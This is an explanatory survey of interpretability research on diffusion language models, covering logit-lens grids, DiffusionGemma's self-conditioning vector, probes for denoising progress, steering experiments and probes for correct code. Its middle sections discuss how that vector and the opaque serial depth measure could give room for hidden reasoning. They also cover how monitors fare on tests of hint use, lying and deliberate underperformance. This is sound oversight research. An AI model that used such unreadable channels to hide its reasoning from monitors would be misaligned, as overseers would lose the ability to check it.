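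$$\hat y_{k,l}^{\,j}=\arg\max_v\,\big[W\,\mathcal N(h_{k,l}^{\,j})\big]_v$$

Here $W$ has one row for each vocabulary entry, $\mathcal N$ is the rescaling that the network applies just before its output, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A word's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled state. For example, if we ignore the rescaling and the rows for "12" and "7" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a hidden state of (2, 3) gives "7" the higher score. If later layers add (4, 0.5), the state becomes (6, 3.5) and the lens returns "12".

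The method, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, needs no training. It relies on the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its update, so early and late states should share roughly the same coordinates.

The lens gives one word per layer for each token in an autoregressive model, but in a diffusion model it does so at every denoising step, which produces a grid of layers and steps for each position. The grid below shows what the lens might return for position 7 of the pens example, with invented words in the inner layers.

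| Layer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | of | boxes | pens |
| 26 | boxes | 7 | 12 |
| 32 (last) | 7 | 12 | 12 |

Each column shows how a prediction forms within a single pass, and each row shows how the words committed between passes change the prediction at a fixed depth. Studies of early answers use only the bottom row.

Dream's predictions are offset by one position, so its prediction for position 7 comes from applying the lens to the hidden state at position 6, and its prediction for the first word of the response comes from the last token of the prompt. Without this shift, one would compare a prediction for "pens" with the word "12" and count a correct prediction as wrong.

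### Gradual in small models, abrupt in large ones

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, built such grids for four models. MDLM and SEDD are small models with GPT-2's design, trained on the same web text. MDLM uses a masked diffusion loss like LLaDA's, while SEDD uses a loss called score entropy. They measured agreement, the share of positions where the lens returns the word that ends up in the finished text.

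| Model | Parameters | Layers | Samples and steps | How the final words appear | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 12 | 200 samples, 128 steps | gradually, over all layers | 87% |
| SEDD | 124 million | 12 | 200 samples, 256 steps | gradually, over all layers | 86% |
| Dream | 7 billion | 28 | 100 samples, 64 steps | abruptly, at layer 22 | 93% |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 32 | 64 samples, 64 steps | abruptly, at layer 26 | 100% |

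In MDLM, agreement rises with both depth and time:

| Point in the run | Layer 0 (first) | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.02% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Halfway | 11.3% | 37.9% | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| Last step | 20.9% | 54.9% | 77.4% | 86.9% |

Much of the rise over time comes from words already in the text. Halfway through, about half of the positions are visible. If the last layer reproduces nearly all of those, only about 10 of the 60 points come from masked positions, so the lens is right on about one masked position in five. On masked positions alone, Zhou and colleagues found that the last layer's agreement rose from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the last. They also report more than 80% agreement on visible positions from layer 5 onward. Nearly every position is visible by the last step, so this is hard to reconcile with the 54.9% in the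 table. The two figures may come from different steps or averages.

The 100% for LLaDA is mostly a check that the method works. At the last step the sampler takes the remaining words directly from the last layer's predictions, so the two should match. Dream's agreement on visible words peaked at 97.6% at step 32 and fell to 66.4% by the last step. Zhou and colleagues think the drop occurs because nearly complete text is unlike what Dream saw in training. Another possible cause is that the masked diffusion loss scores only masked positions, so training never required the network to reproduce visible words.

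The contrast between the small and large models is hard to attribute to size alone, because they also differ in training text and origin. In addition, MDLM and SEDD take the noise level as an extra input that adjusts their output layer, while LLaDA and Dream do not. For MDLM, the smooth surface appears only when the lens includes that adjustment. With the bare output matrix, MDLM's agreement never exceeds about 8%, whereas SEDD's still reaches 72%. Zhou and colleagues attribute MDLM's gap to the noise level, but their fuller lens also adds the normalisation that the bare one omits, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The boundaries at layers 22 and 26 are both roughly 80% of the way through their networks, although the team sampled only about every second layer of the large models.

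Below those layers the lens returns few of the final words, but the hidden states still contain information about the text. Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes to tell favourable from hostile film reviews with half of each review masked. The probes scored 97.6% at Dream's layer 13 and 95.5% at LLaDA's layer 14, well before either model's boundary. These scores are probably too high. The team passed each of 2,000 reviews through the model with three different random maskings, and if copies of the same review landed in both the training and test folds, the probe could partly recognise the review. Even so, the gap between the lens and probe results is large.

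### Smooth movement, sudden words

The words can change abruptly even when the vectors do not. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran LLaDA 8B Instruct on ten GSM8K questions, generating 128 tokens in 64 steps. They compared the hidden states of adjacent layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.930, and the largest change was between the word embeddings and the first layer.

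Even with a cosine of 0.93, each layer changes the state substantially, though most of the earlier state remains. The angle is about 22 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 37% of that length.

Zhong and colleagues then applied the logit lens, using the final normalisation and excluding the mask token. Early layers predicted few of the final words, and the clearest gains came in the last layers, as in Zhou and colleagues' grid. In the later layers, more predictions changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Steady movement can produce a sudden result when a score crosses a threshold. For example, if the right word's score is 0 at layer 20 and rises by 1 per layer, while a wrong word's score stays at 5.5, the lens returns the wrong word up to layer 25 and the right one from layer 26.

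They also ran the model with some layers removed. The intact model solved seven of the ten questions. Average accuracy fell to 60.9% with one layer removed, 48.8% with two adjacent layers removed, and 28.8% with four removed. The model solved none of the questions without its first four layers, three without layers 15 to 18, and one without its last four. The middle layers therefore matter, even though the lens finds few of the final words there. With only ten questions, a difference of one or two correct answers means little. The team studied only LLaDA models, so it is unclear whether the pattern is specific to diffusion models.

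From one step to the next, LLaDA's last hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99. By the same geometry, that is a change of 14 to 28% of a vector's length, at or above the 6 to 14% that Amin and colleagues measured in the deeper layers. Because the states were so similar, Zhong and colleagues chose to reuse the old one. They added a small module to the first layer that lets the network attend to the previous step's last hidden state, and fine-tuned the model to use it. On GSM8K, with 256 tokens, the instruct model's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.5%. Most of that gain came from the fine-tuning, since the same training without the module gave 83.2%. The module made more difference to the base model on GSM8K (79.2% with it, 71.3% without) and to the instruct model on Countdown (29.3% with it, 25.4% without).

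The module also makes the run harder to follow, because a hidden state passed alongside the text could carry information that never appears in words.

### The vector that DiffusionGemma passes on

DiffusionGemma has such a side channel by design, called self-conditioning. After each step it turns the word probabilities at each position into one vector:

$$S_k=\mathrm{softmax}(\ell_k/c_k)\,W_E$$

Here $\ell_k$ denotes the logits at step $k$, $W_E$ contains the embedding of each vocabulary entry (the vector that represents it in the network's input), and $c_k$ is a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during the run. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities. If "3" has probability 0.7 and "12" has 0.3 after sharpening, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 2), the vector is their weighted average, (0.7, 0.6).

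At the next step, a small network of 7.8 million parameters transforms this vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the word on the canvas at that position. At the first step the vector is zero. When the sampler replaces an uncertain word with a random one, the prediction disappears from the text but remains in the vector, so anyone reading only the canvas misses part of the next step's input.

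In Google DeepMind's design, the vector is always a weighted average of word embeddings. That makes it easier to read than the raw hidden state in Zhong and colleagues' method, but an average over 262,000 vocabulary entries can still hold a lot of detail in small probabilities.

### Opaque serial depth

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this channel hides reasoning. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, which also built the model. It starts with opaque serial depth, a measure from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable state. Calculating it involves rewriting the network and its sampler as a circuit of simple logical operations, marking the points that a person can read, and finding the longest path that avoids them. Operations add to the depth only when they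 must run one after another.

In an autoregressive model, the path ends whenever the model writes a token, so its depth is about one pass through the network. In DiffusionGemma, if nobody can read the vector, the path continues through all the steps of a canvas. The table gives upper bounds from an automatic counting tool for a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
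|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vector unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, vector readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The middle row is a worst case. The sampler usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the depth to around a third of that figure, still nine or ten times Gemma's. The counts are also rough because the tool includes a sorting operation that Gemma 4 26B A4B needs to send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, although the network later undoes the sort. The larger Gemma 4 31B has no such sorting, so it gets a lower count of 13,750.

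The 1.1 figure depends on both the canvas and the vector being readable. Depth measures only how much room the model would have for hidden reasoning in the chain, not whether it uses the chain that way.

### Cutting the vector down to a few words

To test the assumption, Engels and colleagues discarded most of the vector's content and checked whether the model still worked. They kept the probabilities of only the most probable words at each position and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. For example, if the probabilities are 0.55 for "3", 0.25 for "4", 0.15 for "12" and 0.05 in total for thousands of other words, the filtered vector keeps the first three and gives all the others equal probability, so differences among those others can no longer carry information.

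Keeping only the eight most probable words at each position, or only those with a probability of at least 0.03, was enough to match the unmodified model on tests of coding, competition maths and graduate-level science. Stricter limits tended to lower the scores. The 0.03 rule keeps at most 33 words per position, and far fewer when the model is confident.

To interpret the surviving words, the team ran the model on 800 real user prompts for the full 48 steps and sorted the words into categories. A word counted as explained if it matched the final word at its own position or at any of the ten positions on either side, or if it was among the 50 words closest in meaning to one of those final words. Under the 0.03 rule, more than 85% of words were explained even at the first steps. The top-eight rule left many unexplained, especially late in the run, when one word has nearly all the probability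 and the other seven are close to noise.

This supports the view that the vector mostly holds guesses about the text, but the categories are broad. About a thousand vocabulary entries (21 positions with 50 neighbours each) count as explained at any position, so common words and punctuation will often match by chance. Even so, up to 15% of the early words fit no category. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not conclusive, since even ordinary written reasoning can mislead a reader.

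### Keeping only the top word

Other researchers repeated the experiment, keeping only the top word at each position. The model often repeated the same token until it ran out of room, which they traced mostly to the sampler. When they allowed up to 96 steps instead of 48, sharpened less and set a stricter limit on which words the sampler accepts, the loops largely disappeared and the model performed well with the top word alone. Google DeepMind had seen similar loops in a version of the model from before reinforcement learning, when it ran with only 48 steps.

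Doubling the number of steps makes the result harder to interpret. The model doesn't need the rest of the distribution to solve these problems, but may use it to solve them in fewer steps.

The same researchers then looked for tasks in which the discarded words matter. They asked the model to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally answers "G, J". During the run they added some probability to "H" in the vector, keeping "G" the most likely, and one step later the second letter changed from "J" to "K". The model could also shift several added letters at once, more often than chance would predict. Moving a letter along the alphabet may be a simple rotation inside the network, which would turn a mixture of letters into the matching mixture of answers. They found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute value.

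In that experiment the researchers inserted the extra words themselves. To see the model do this on its own, they asked it for a sentence that reads the same backwards word by word. The draft began as "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which fails that test, and after a few steps it changed to a correct answer, "All for one and one for all". The second phrase had been gaining probability while the first was still the most probable, and when the researchers removed the second phrase's words from the distribution, the change didn't happen. Keeping only the most probable word at each position would have discarded the correct phrase, but a person could have read both in the probabilities.

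### What the drafts contain

Even if a person can read every step, they may not be able to follow how the model gets from one to the next. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, whether a person can read each intermediate state, from algorithmic transparency, whether those states are enough to reconstruct how the model reached its answer. They explored algorithmic transparency through case studies.

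One is about length. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model gave nearly 100% probability to padding from about position 55 after the first step, though most of the words before that were still uncertain. The final response had 50 tokens. Adding up the probability that each position is not padding gives an expected length:

$$\mathbb{E}_k[L]=\sum_i\big(1-p_k^{(i)}\big)$$

where $p_k^{(i)}$ is the probability of padding at position $i$ after step $k$. With probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1 at four positions, the expected length is 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.3 tokens. When the team varied the number of sentences in the photosynthesis request, this estimate tracked the real length after one step and was nearly exact two steps later.

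In another case, later text changed earlier text. The prompt asks how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer given before the reasoning. At step 4 the top answer was 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in the reasoning below, and the answer changed to 8. Engels and colleagues call the 9 incorrect, but 400 is itself a square, so 9 is right if the range includes its endpoints. The answer followed the reasoning, though this may be a change of convention more than a corrected mistake. In other runs an early answer stayed fixed, often because changing it would have shifted all the words after it.

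When generating code, the model tended to write the function's name and central loop first, then the variables and comments above the loop. This order is visible in the predictions, but a monitor that reads only the finished program would miss it.

Sometimes the model assigns high probability to a word before settling on its position. When the model wrote a function about balanced brackets, the word "bracket" first had moderate probability at several neighbouring positions. The team calls this token smearing. Whole sentences can overlap in the same way. At step 3 of the squares example, the model gave roughly equal probability to a version with a two-digit answer and a version with a one-digit answer, in which every later word stood one position to the left. The team found this sequence smearing only as a matter of word position, with no convincing case of the model holding two sentences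 with different meanings at once.

The most important case for safety is intermediate-context reasoning, in which a word needed for the answer never appears in the final text. The model had to continue a number sequence like the Fibonacci series, where each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. In the ordinary Fibonacci series, 13 would become "1Gold", but the next term needs the 13. In successful runs, the model often wrote the digit 3, worked out the later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", though it sometimes failed to make the replacement. Engels and colleagues call the 3 causally necessary, which is plausible, but they infer this from the order of events. They leave a test of the claim to future work, using activation patching across steps to swap hidden states between runs.

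### Monitoring the output

Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by having a second model, a monitor, read what the first one writes. Engels and colleagues therefore ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through a set of monitoring tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In one type of test, the researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor can tell from the written reasoning if the hint changed the answer. In another, the monitor looks for signs of theorems that are required to solve the problem.

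The two models scored about the same. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter on every test, which should make monitoring harder if anything, so the length probably doesn't explain the result. But only six of the twelve datasets allowed a comparison. In five others, at least one model barely responded to the change in the prompt. In the remaining one, which checks whether a model lies about having seen a missing image, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The excluded tests also include the one for deliberate underperformance, so the comparison provides little evidence about deception.

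The responses also ran over many canvases. Each finished canvas is plain text, so the model writes long reasoning out in readable words every 256 tokens. Most of the unusual behaviour in the case studies happens inside one canvas, and nobody has yet measured how well a monitor works when all the reasoning fits in one canvas.

The researchers who kept only the top word found some evidence on this by replacing parts of the model's reasoning with random words, holding those words in place at every step, and counting how often the answer changed. On problems where it rarely changed, the answer had typically settled before the reasoning. On harder problems, the answer changed often and settled only after the reasoning was in place. This matches what happens in LLaDA, where the answer to an easy question can appear before its working, so the written reasoning for an easy question may be a justification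 added afterwards.

### Why the lens failed inside DiffusionGemma

All of these readings use the model's final predictions. Engels and colleagues also tried to read DiffusionGemma's inner layers, but they "struggled to get the logit lens working well" and did not determine why. Zhou and colleagues, however, report success with the same method on four models.

The results may differ less than they seem to. In Dream and LLaDA, the lens finds the final words only in roughly the last fifth of the layers, so it doesn't find them in the middle layers of those models either. The agreement score also counts words already visible in the text, which raises it without showing anything about the model's reasoning.

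DiffusionGemma could also be harder to read. It fills uncertain positions with random words instead of a mask that only marks a word as missing. The embeddings of those words go into the same running sum as the prediction, and so does the self-conditioning vector, which carries the previous step's guess. The lens may show the random word or the previous guess where a researcher expects the current one.

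The offset that matters for Dream may also matter for DiffusionGemma. In diffusion mode, DiffusionGemma predicts the word at each position from that same position, but its weights came from an autoregressive model and can still predict the next word. Some inner layers might therefore still predict the next word. An easy test would be to compare the lens's output with the words at both positions.

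MDLM is a reminder that the lens depends on the right final transformation. Its hidden states gave 8% agreement with one version of the lens and 87% with another. Engels and colleagues suggest trying the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer. The researchers who repeated the top-word experiment used a related method, the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies an inner state by its average effect on the last layer:

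$$\text{scores}=W\,\bar J_l\,h_{k,l}^{\,j}$$

Here $\bar J_l$ is the matrix of those average effects for layer $l$, estimated on ordinary text. Applying it recovered intermediate words from DiffusionGemma's inner layers, in some cases a number at a position earlier than where it appears in the text. This suggests that the inner layers contain readable words, and that the plain logit lens reads them in the wrong coordinates.

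## How hidden states encode the progress of denoising

The logit lens shows which word a hidden state makes most likely. Hidden states also contain information about the whole response, including how much of it the sampler has filled in, although LLaDA and Dream never receive this figure as an input. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes leaving it out as a standard choice that lets the user pick any number of steps, since the network needs neither the current step nor the total.

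A perfect predictor would not need the share of masks, but a real network could use it to estimate, with little computation, how confident to be about a missing word. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli et al., July 2026) tests whether LLaDA-1.5 and Dream compute such an estimate and whether it affects their predictions.

### Reading progress from one hidden state

A separate probe for each layer predicted the denoising progress τ from the hidden state of a single token at one step. The main probe was a five-layer neural network, with about 10.5 million weights when the hidden state has 4,096 entries. The team trained it on 300 examples, each covering a whole denoising run, and validated it on another 100. They varied the response length and the number of steps to cover more conditions.

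They scored the probes by $R^2$, which compares the squared error with the variance of τ:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau-\hat\tau)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the probe's estimate. A probe that always returned the average τ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. In LLaDA the score stayed above 0.5 at every layer, but only slightly above it near the output. Dream showed a similar trend.

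If τ takes all values from 0 to 1 equally often, its variance is 1/12, and an $R^2$ of 0.5 means a typical error of about 0.20. When the response is 40% complete, a probe with this $R^2$ would usually estimate between 20% and 60%. The last layers therefore give only a rough idea of progress. With an $R^2$ of 0.9, the typical error would be 0.09.

Probes for masked positions did slightly better than probes for unmasked ones, but both worked, so the information is not confined to the gaps.

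Linear probes did well in the early and middle layers, then declined much faster than the larger probe. In the final layers they were no better than always predicting the average. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the information is still there but in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Another possibility is that the larger probe infers progress from other things in the hidden state. Near the output, a state mostly reflects the word the network is about to predict and the probability it assigns to that word. A state that strongly favours one word probably comes from late in the run, and the larger probe could learn that rule even if the network never computes progress at that layer.

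Because the hidden states encode progress, a probe on these models doesn't need the step number as an extra input. But a probe for another property that becomes more common during the run can score well just by detecting progress.

### Counting masks without training

Attention might provide the mask count for free. An attention layer gives each position a weighted average of vectors from the other positions. If the weights are all equal, the average over $N$ tokens, $M$ of them masks, is

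$$o=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_n=\frac{M}{N}\,v_{\square}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n\ \text{visible}} v_n$$

where $v_\square$ is the vector that every mask contributes (ignoring differences in position). The first term always points the same way, and its length is proportional to the share of masks. With a 16-token prompt and an eight-token response, that share is 8/24 at the start, 4/24 halfway through and 0 at the end. A linear probe could read it from any position after a single layer.

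An untrained network has roughly equal attention weights. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with random weights, left-to-right attention and no positional inputs. The network's attention weights were almost even, but a small probe could still estimate each token's position, because later tokens average over more tokens and their outputs therefore vary less. This mechanism depends on left-to-right attention, so it does not apply directly to LLaDA. But it shows that a probe can find information that the network did not learn through training.

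Rulli and colleagues do not report a test on an untrained network, so we cannot tell from their probe scores whether LLaDA learned to track progress or whether any network of its design would do so. The count in the formula also includes the prompt, so a probe would need more than $M/N$ to recover τ across prompts of different lengths. The high scores therefore suggest that the probe uses something better than this ratio, but only a test on an untrained network could show how much better.

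In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) found the same signal in six small masked diffusion models with two or three attention layers. A linear probe could not predict the share of masks from the input embeddings ($R^2$ about 0), but after the first attention layer $R^2$ was 0.82 to 0.91 at both masked and visible positions. This is what the averaging formula predicts. They report no untrained control either.

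Even if the count comes for free, the network still has to learn to use it.

### One hundred averages

To isolate the progress signal, Rulli and colleagues sorted hidden states into 100 bins by denoising progress and averaged each bin over many examples and all response positions. This gave 3,200 average vectors for LLaDA's 32 layers and 2,800 for Dream's 28.

They then ran the existing probes on these averages. The correlation between the probe's estimate and the bin's true progress was 0.976 for LLaDA and 0.962 for Dream, where 1 would mean the points lie on a straight line. This is a useful consistency check but not independent evidence, because the team had trained the probes on the same kind of states that the averages summarise.

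At most layers, the first principal component of the 100 average vectors, the direction along which they vary most, accounts for more than 90% of their variance. Individual hidden states vary in many more directions. Plotted on the first two components, the averages form a parabola, which is the same at nearly all layers once each axis is scaled to the same spread. This scaling exaggerates the bend, because if the first component accounts for at least 90% of the variance, the second accounts for at most 10% and is stretched at least threefold relative to the first.

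In LLaDA, the direction for a given level of progress is similar across most layers. In Dream, the directions are similar within each of three groups of layers (1 to 6, 7 to 20 and 21 to 27), but not very similar between groups. In both models, the direction at the last layer is nearly perpendicular to those at the other layers.

Part of this simplicity may come from the way the team computed the averages. Each one pools masked and unmasked positions, and the proportions change with τ. Writing $m_\square$ for the average state at masked positions and $m_w$ for the average state at positions that hold a word,

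$$\mu(\tau)=(1-\tau)\,m_\square+\tau\,m_w$$

Suppose for the moment that neither group average changes during the run, with $m_\square$ = (2, 0) and $m_w$ = (2, 4). The pooled average is (2, 1) at τ = 0.25 and (2, 3) at τ = 0.75. It moves steadily along a straight line, so one component would account for all the variation and a probe could read progress from it, even though no masked state contained any information about progress. The difference between two averages would be

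$$\mu(\hat\tau)-\mu(\tau)=(\hat\tau-\tau)\,(m_w-m_\square)$$

which only marks the difference between a gap and a word.

This is an inference from the formula for the averages. *Subliminal Clocks* does not discuss it in the main text or appendices, although it does report separate probes for masked and unmasked positions. Progress can be read from masked states alone, so the mixture cannot be the whole explanation. The bend in the curve also suggests that the group averages change. Nobody has measured how much of the pooled difference comes from each source, but this could be done by averaging masked and unmasked positions separately and swapping each average only for one of the same kind.

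### Swapping one average for another

To test whether the signal affects predictions, the team took every hidden state at one layer, subtracted the average for the current level of progress, and added the average for another level. If the average is (1, 0) at τ = 0.2 and (4, 2) at τ = 0.8, changing the level from 0.2 to 0.8 turns a state of (3, 5) into (6, 7).

The control used random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the hidden states at that step and layer, so they tended to point in directions in which the states already vary. This is a stricter control than using vectors with arbitrary directions.

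They measured the changes in entropy and in confidence, the probability of the top word. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the steered distribution $\tilde p$ is from the original $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{\tilde p(v)}$$

For example, if steering changes the probabilities of two words from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1, confidence rises by 0.1, entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.33, and the divergence is 0.04.

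The effects were strongest in the late layers, at layer 29 in LLaDA and layer 25 in Dream. Swapping in the average from a later stage made the model more confident and lowered its entropy, while swapping in one from an earlier stage had the opposite effect. The divergence grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the two stages. Random vectors produced no consistent trend in confidence or entropy, but they caused about half as much divergence. Much of the divergence therefore comes from changing the states at all, and the best evidence for a specific signal is that later and earlier stages shift confidence and entropy in opposite directions. The results were similar for responses of 64 and 128 tokens.

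Steering along only the first principal component gave similar results, and using two components almost matched the full swap. Steering with the part of the difference outside those components, scaled up to the same length, had weak effects that followed no trend.

They also checked how steering affected test scores. The columns give the progress bin they steered towards, and the figures are percentages. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of inference.

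| Model and test | No steering | 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 84.3 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 44.5 | 41.6 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| LLaDA, StrategyQA | 69.5 | 63.1 | 69.5 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 68.8 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 56.9 | 23.1 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 35.0 | 28.0 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 29.4 | 23.8 |
| Dream, StrategyQA | 68.3 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

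LLaDA's GSM8K score fell by at most 3.3 points, even when a push made its hidden states signal the wrong stage of denoising. LLaDA may still need this signal, because the layers before the push ran normally and may already have determined most of the words.

Dream's score on GSM8K fell from 68.8% to 23.1% when Rulli and colleagues steered it towards the end of the run. In the failed answers they examined, Dream had usually committed an end-of-text marker too early and too near the start of the response. The model had learned in training to follow one such marker with more, so a single early marker could empty the whole answer. The researchers conclude that the signal is linked to which words are likely at each stage and is not a neutral counter. A simple explanation is that many positions already hold end-of-text markers late in a run, so the pooled late average partly represents those markers,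 and adding it everywhere would favour them.

### Later layers undo early changes

In the early layers, steering had little more effect than a random push. To find out why, the team changed the signal at layer 6 of LLaDA and tracked the probes' estimates of progress through the later layers, comparing steered and unsteered states:

$$\bar\delta_l=\mathbb{E}_k\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_j\big[\phi_l(\tilde h_{k,l}^{\,j})-\phi_l(h_{k,l}^{\,j})\big]\Big|$$

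Here $\phi_l$ is the probe for layer $l$, and $\tilde h$ is the steered state. The gap shrank with depth and was almost zero in the final layers. The measure averages over positions before taking the absolute value, so it would also be zero if the probe's readings were 0.2 too high at half the positions and 0.2 too low at the other half.

Later layers corrected the steering least when it was aimed at the very end of the run. At early denoising steps, when that target is furthest away, the change to the hidden states persisted up to layer 31. At later steps, the first few layers after the steering removed most of the change.

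The network could recover the right value after the team shifted every position because adding the same vector everywhere leaves the differences between positions unchanged. Masked positions still differ from filled ones, so later attention layers can count the masks again. The team also found that, within a layer, the average outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network (the part that processes each position separately) point in nearly opposite directions. They suggest that this opposition helps the model correct the signal, but they did not identify the circuit that computes it.

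Autoregressive models show similar behaviour. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads and found that later parts of the network often made up for the loss, though imperfectly and by amounts that varied between prompts. *Stories in Space* (2026) added a happiness direction at one early layer and found that the effect faded within a few layers, but lasted to the output when eight neighbouring layers were steered. Steering several layers might also work on LLaDA's progress signal, but Rulli and colleagues steered one layer at a time.

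### Steering where linear probes fail

The layers where steering has the most effect are close to those where linear probes do worst. Both can be true because a probe has to estimate progress from one hidden state, while the steering vector is an average over thousands of them. Suppose progress accounts for one tenth of the variance along some direction, and the predicted word accounts for the rest. A linear probe using only that direction could reach an R² of at most 0.1, but averaging over many states would still clearly reveal the shift that comes with progress. Adding that shift to every state can change the output even though no single state shows it.

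The mismatch also suggests a less interesting explanation for the steering results. Hidden states late in a run typically belong to confident predictions, so adding the average difference between late and early states could raise confidence directly, whether or not the network has a separate estimate of progress. A change at layer 29 also passes through only a few more layers before the model predicts a word, so there is little opportunity to undo it. The coherent results at layer 29 show that this direction affects confidence, but they are weak evidence that LLaDA uses a count of masks to set its confidence.

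Catruna and Radoi found better evidence for that claim in their small models. They took the component that encodes the share of masks from a heavily masked text and inserted it at the same position in a lightly masked one, right after the first attention layer. In all six models, this moved the prediction's entropy towards its value for the heavily masked text, closing 13% to 88% of the gap and about 40% on average. A random change of equal size had little effect. They changed only the position they were predicting, so the result does not depend on a mixture of masked and unmasked positions. But these models have no feed-forward networks, and nobody has shown the same effect in the early layers of LLaDA or Dream.

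Other studies also warn against choosing a layer to steer by how well a probe reads it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe used to detect deceptive answers had little effect on the model's behaviour. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that handle text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes read emotion best at layer 27, but adding a joy direction there raised the probability of joyful text by only 0.02, the same as a random direction. Steering four middle layers together raised it by 0.55. The team calls this a 26-fold gap, though it compares four layers with one. Steering layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but the confidence interval for that figure just included zero.

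The best layers for steering in those models were between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, compared with about 90% for the progress signal in LLaDA and Dream. The difference may come from what each team measured. Joyful text requires many suitable word choices, so steering toward it probably needs several later layers to take effect, while Rulli and colleagues measured confidence at the end of the same pass.

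## Signals of right and wrong answers during denoising

LLaDA sometimes reaches the right answer partway through a run and then overwrites it, and it can settle on a wrong answer just as early. If a signal inside the network predicted a wrong answer midway, the sampler could try to change the outcome while it still had masks to fill. This would also require an intervention that improves the answer.

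Failures are hardest to notice when the wrong answer stays the same during the run, because nothing in the text suggests a problem. This is one reason to look at hidden states. *LOCKR* (2026) defines early-wrong lock-in at the middle of a run. An answer is locked in if it has not changed over the latest half of the steps so far, so in a 64-step run the draft must have shown the same answer for 17 steps in a row.

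### Telling passing programs from failing ones

Code is a convenient place to start because unit tests can check whether a program is right. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed six diffusion models that write code: DiffuCoder-7B, Dream-Coder-7B, Stable-DiffCoder-8B, UltraLLaDA-8B, LLaDA2.0-mini and the 102-billion-parameter LLaDA-flash. Each model made several attempts at problems from MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. They kept only problems with at least one passing and one failing attempt, and compared attempts at the same problem, so a probe could not score well by recognising which problems are hard.

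Each attempt is represented by the average of the hidden states of all its response tokens at one layer. The probe is the mean of the passing attempts minus the mean of the failing ones, and an attempt's score is its component along that direction. Accuracy is measured by AUC, the chance that a passing attempt scores higher than a failing one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a problem with two passing and three failing attempts has six pairs of one passing and one failing attempt, and ranking five of them correctly gives an AUC of 0.83.

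All six models scored above chance. The best layer reached about 0.68 in Stable-DiffCoder and 0.82 in LLaDA-flash, with the other models in between. These scores could come from style if passing programs look tidier. To check, the team made small edits that change what a program does, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and kept only code that still compiled. DiffuCoder's states still separated the passing from the failing variants, though modestly, with an AUC of 0.670 on MBPP+ and 0.692 on HumanEval+.

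The probe had little or no advantage over the best measure of output confidence. On DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842, and the average entropy of the model's predictions, which needs no probe, scored 0.838. Another confidence measure, the probability the model assigns to the program's tokens when the whole response is masked, scored 0.798. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an autoregressive model, the probe scored 0.677 and the model's log probability scored 0.703.

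DiffuCoder's lead of 0.004 is too small to be meaningful. The comparison uses 19 problems with five attempts each, so each problem has only four or six pairs of one right and one wrong attempt, and reversing one pair moves the average by at least 0.009. The team also picked the best layer using the same scores it reported, which favours the probe.

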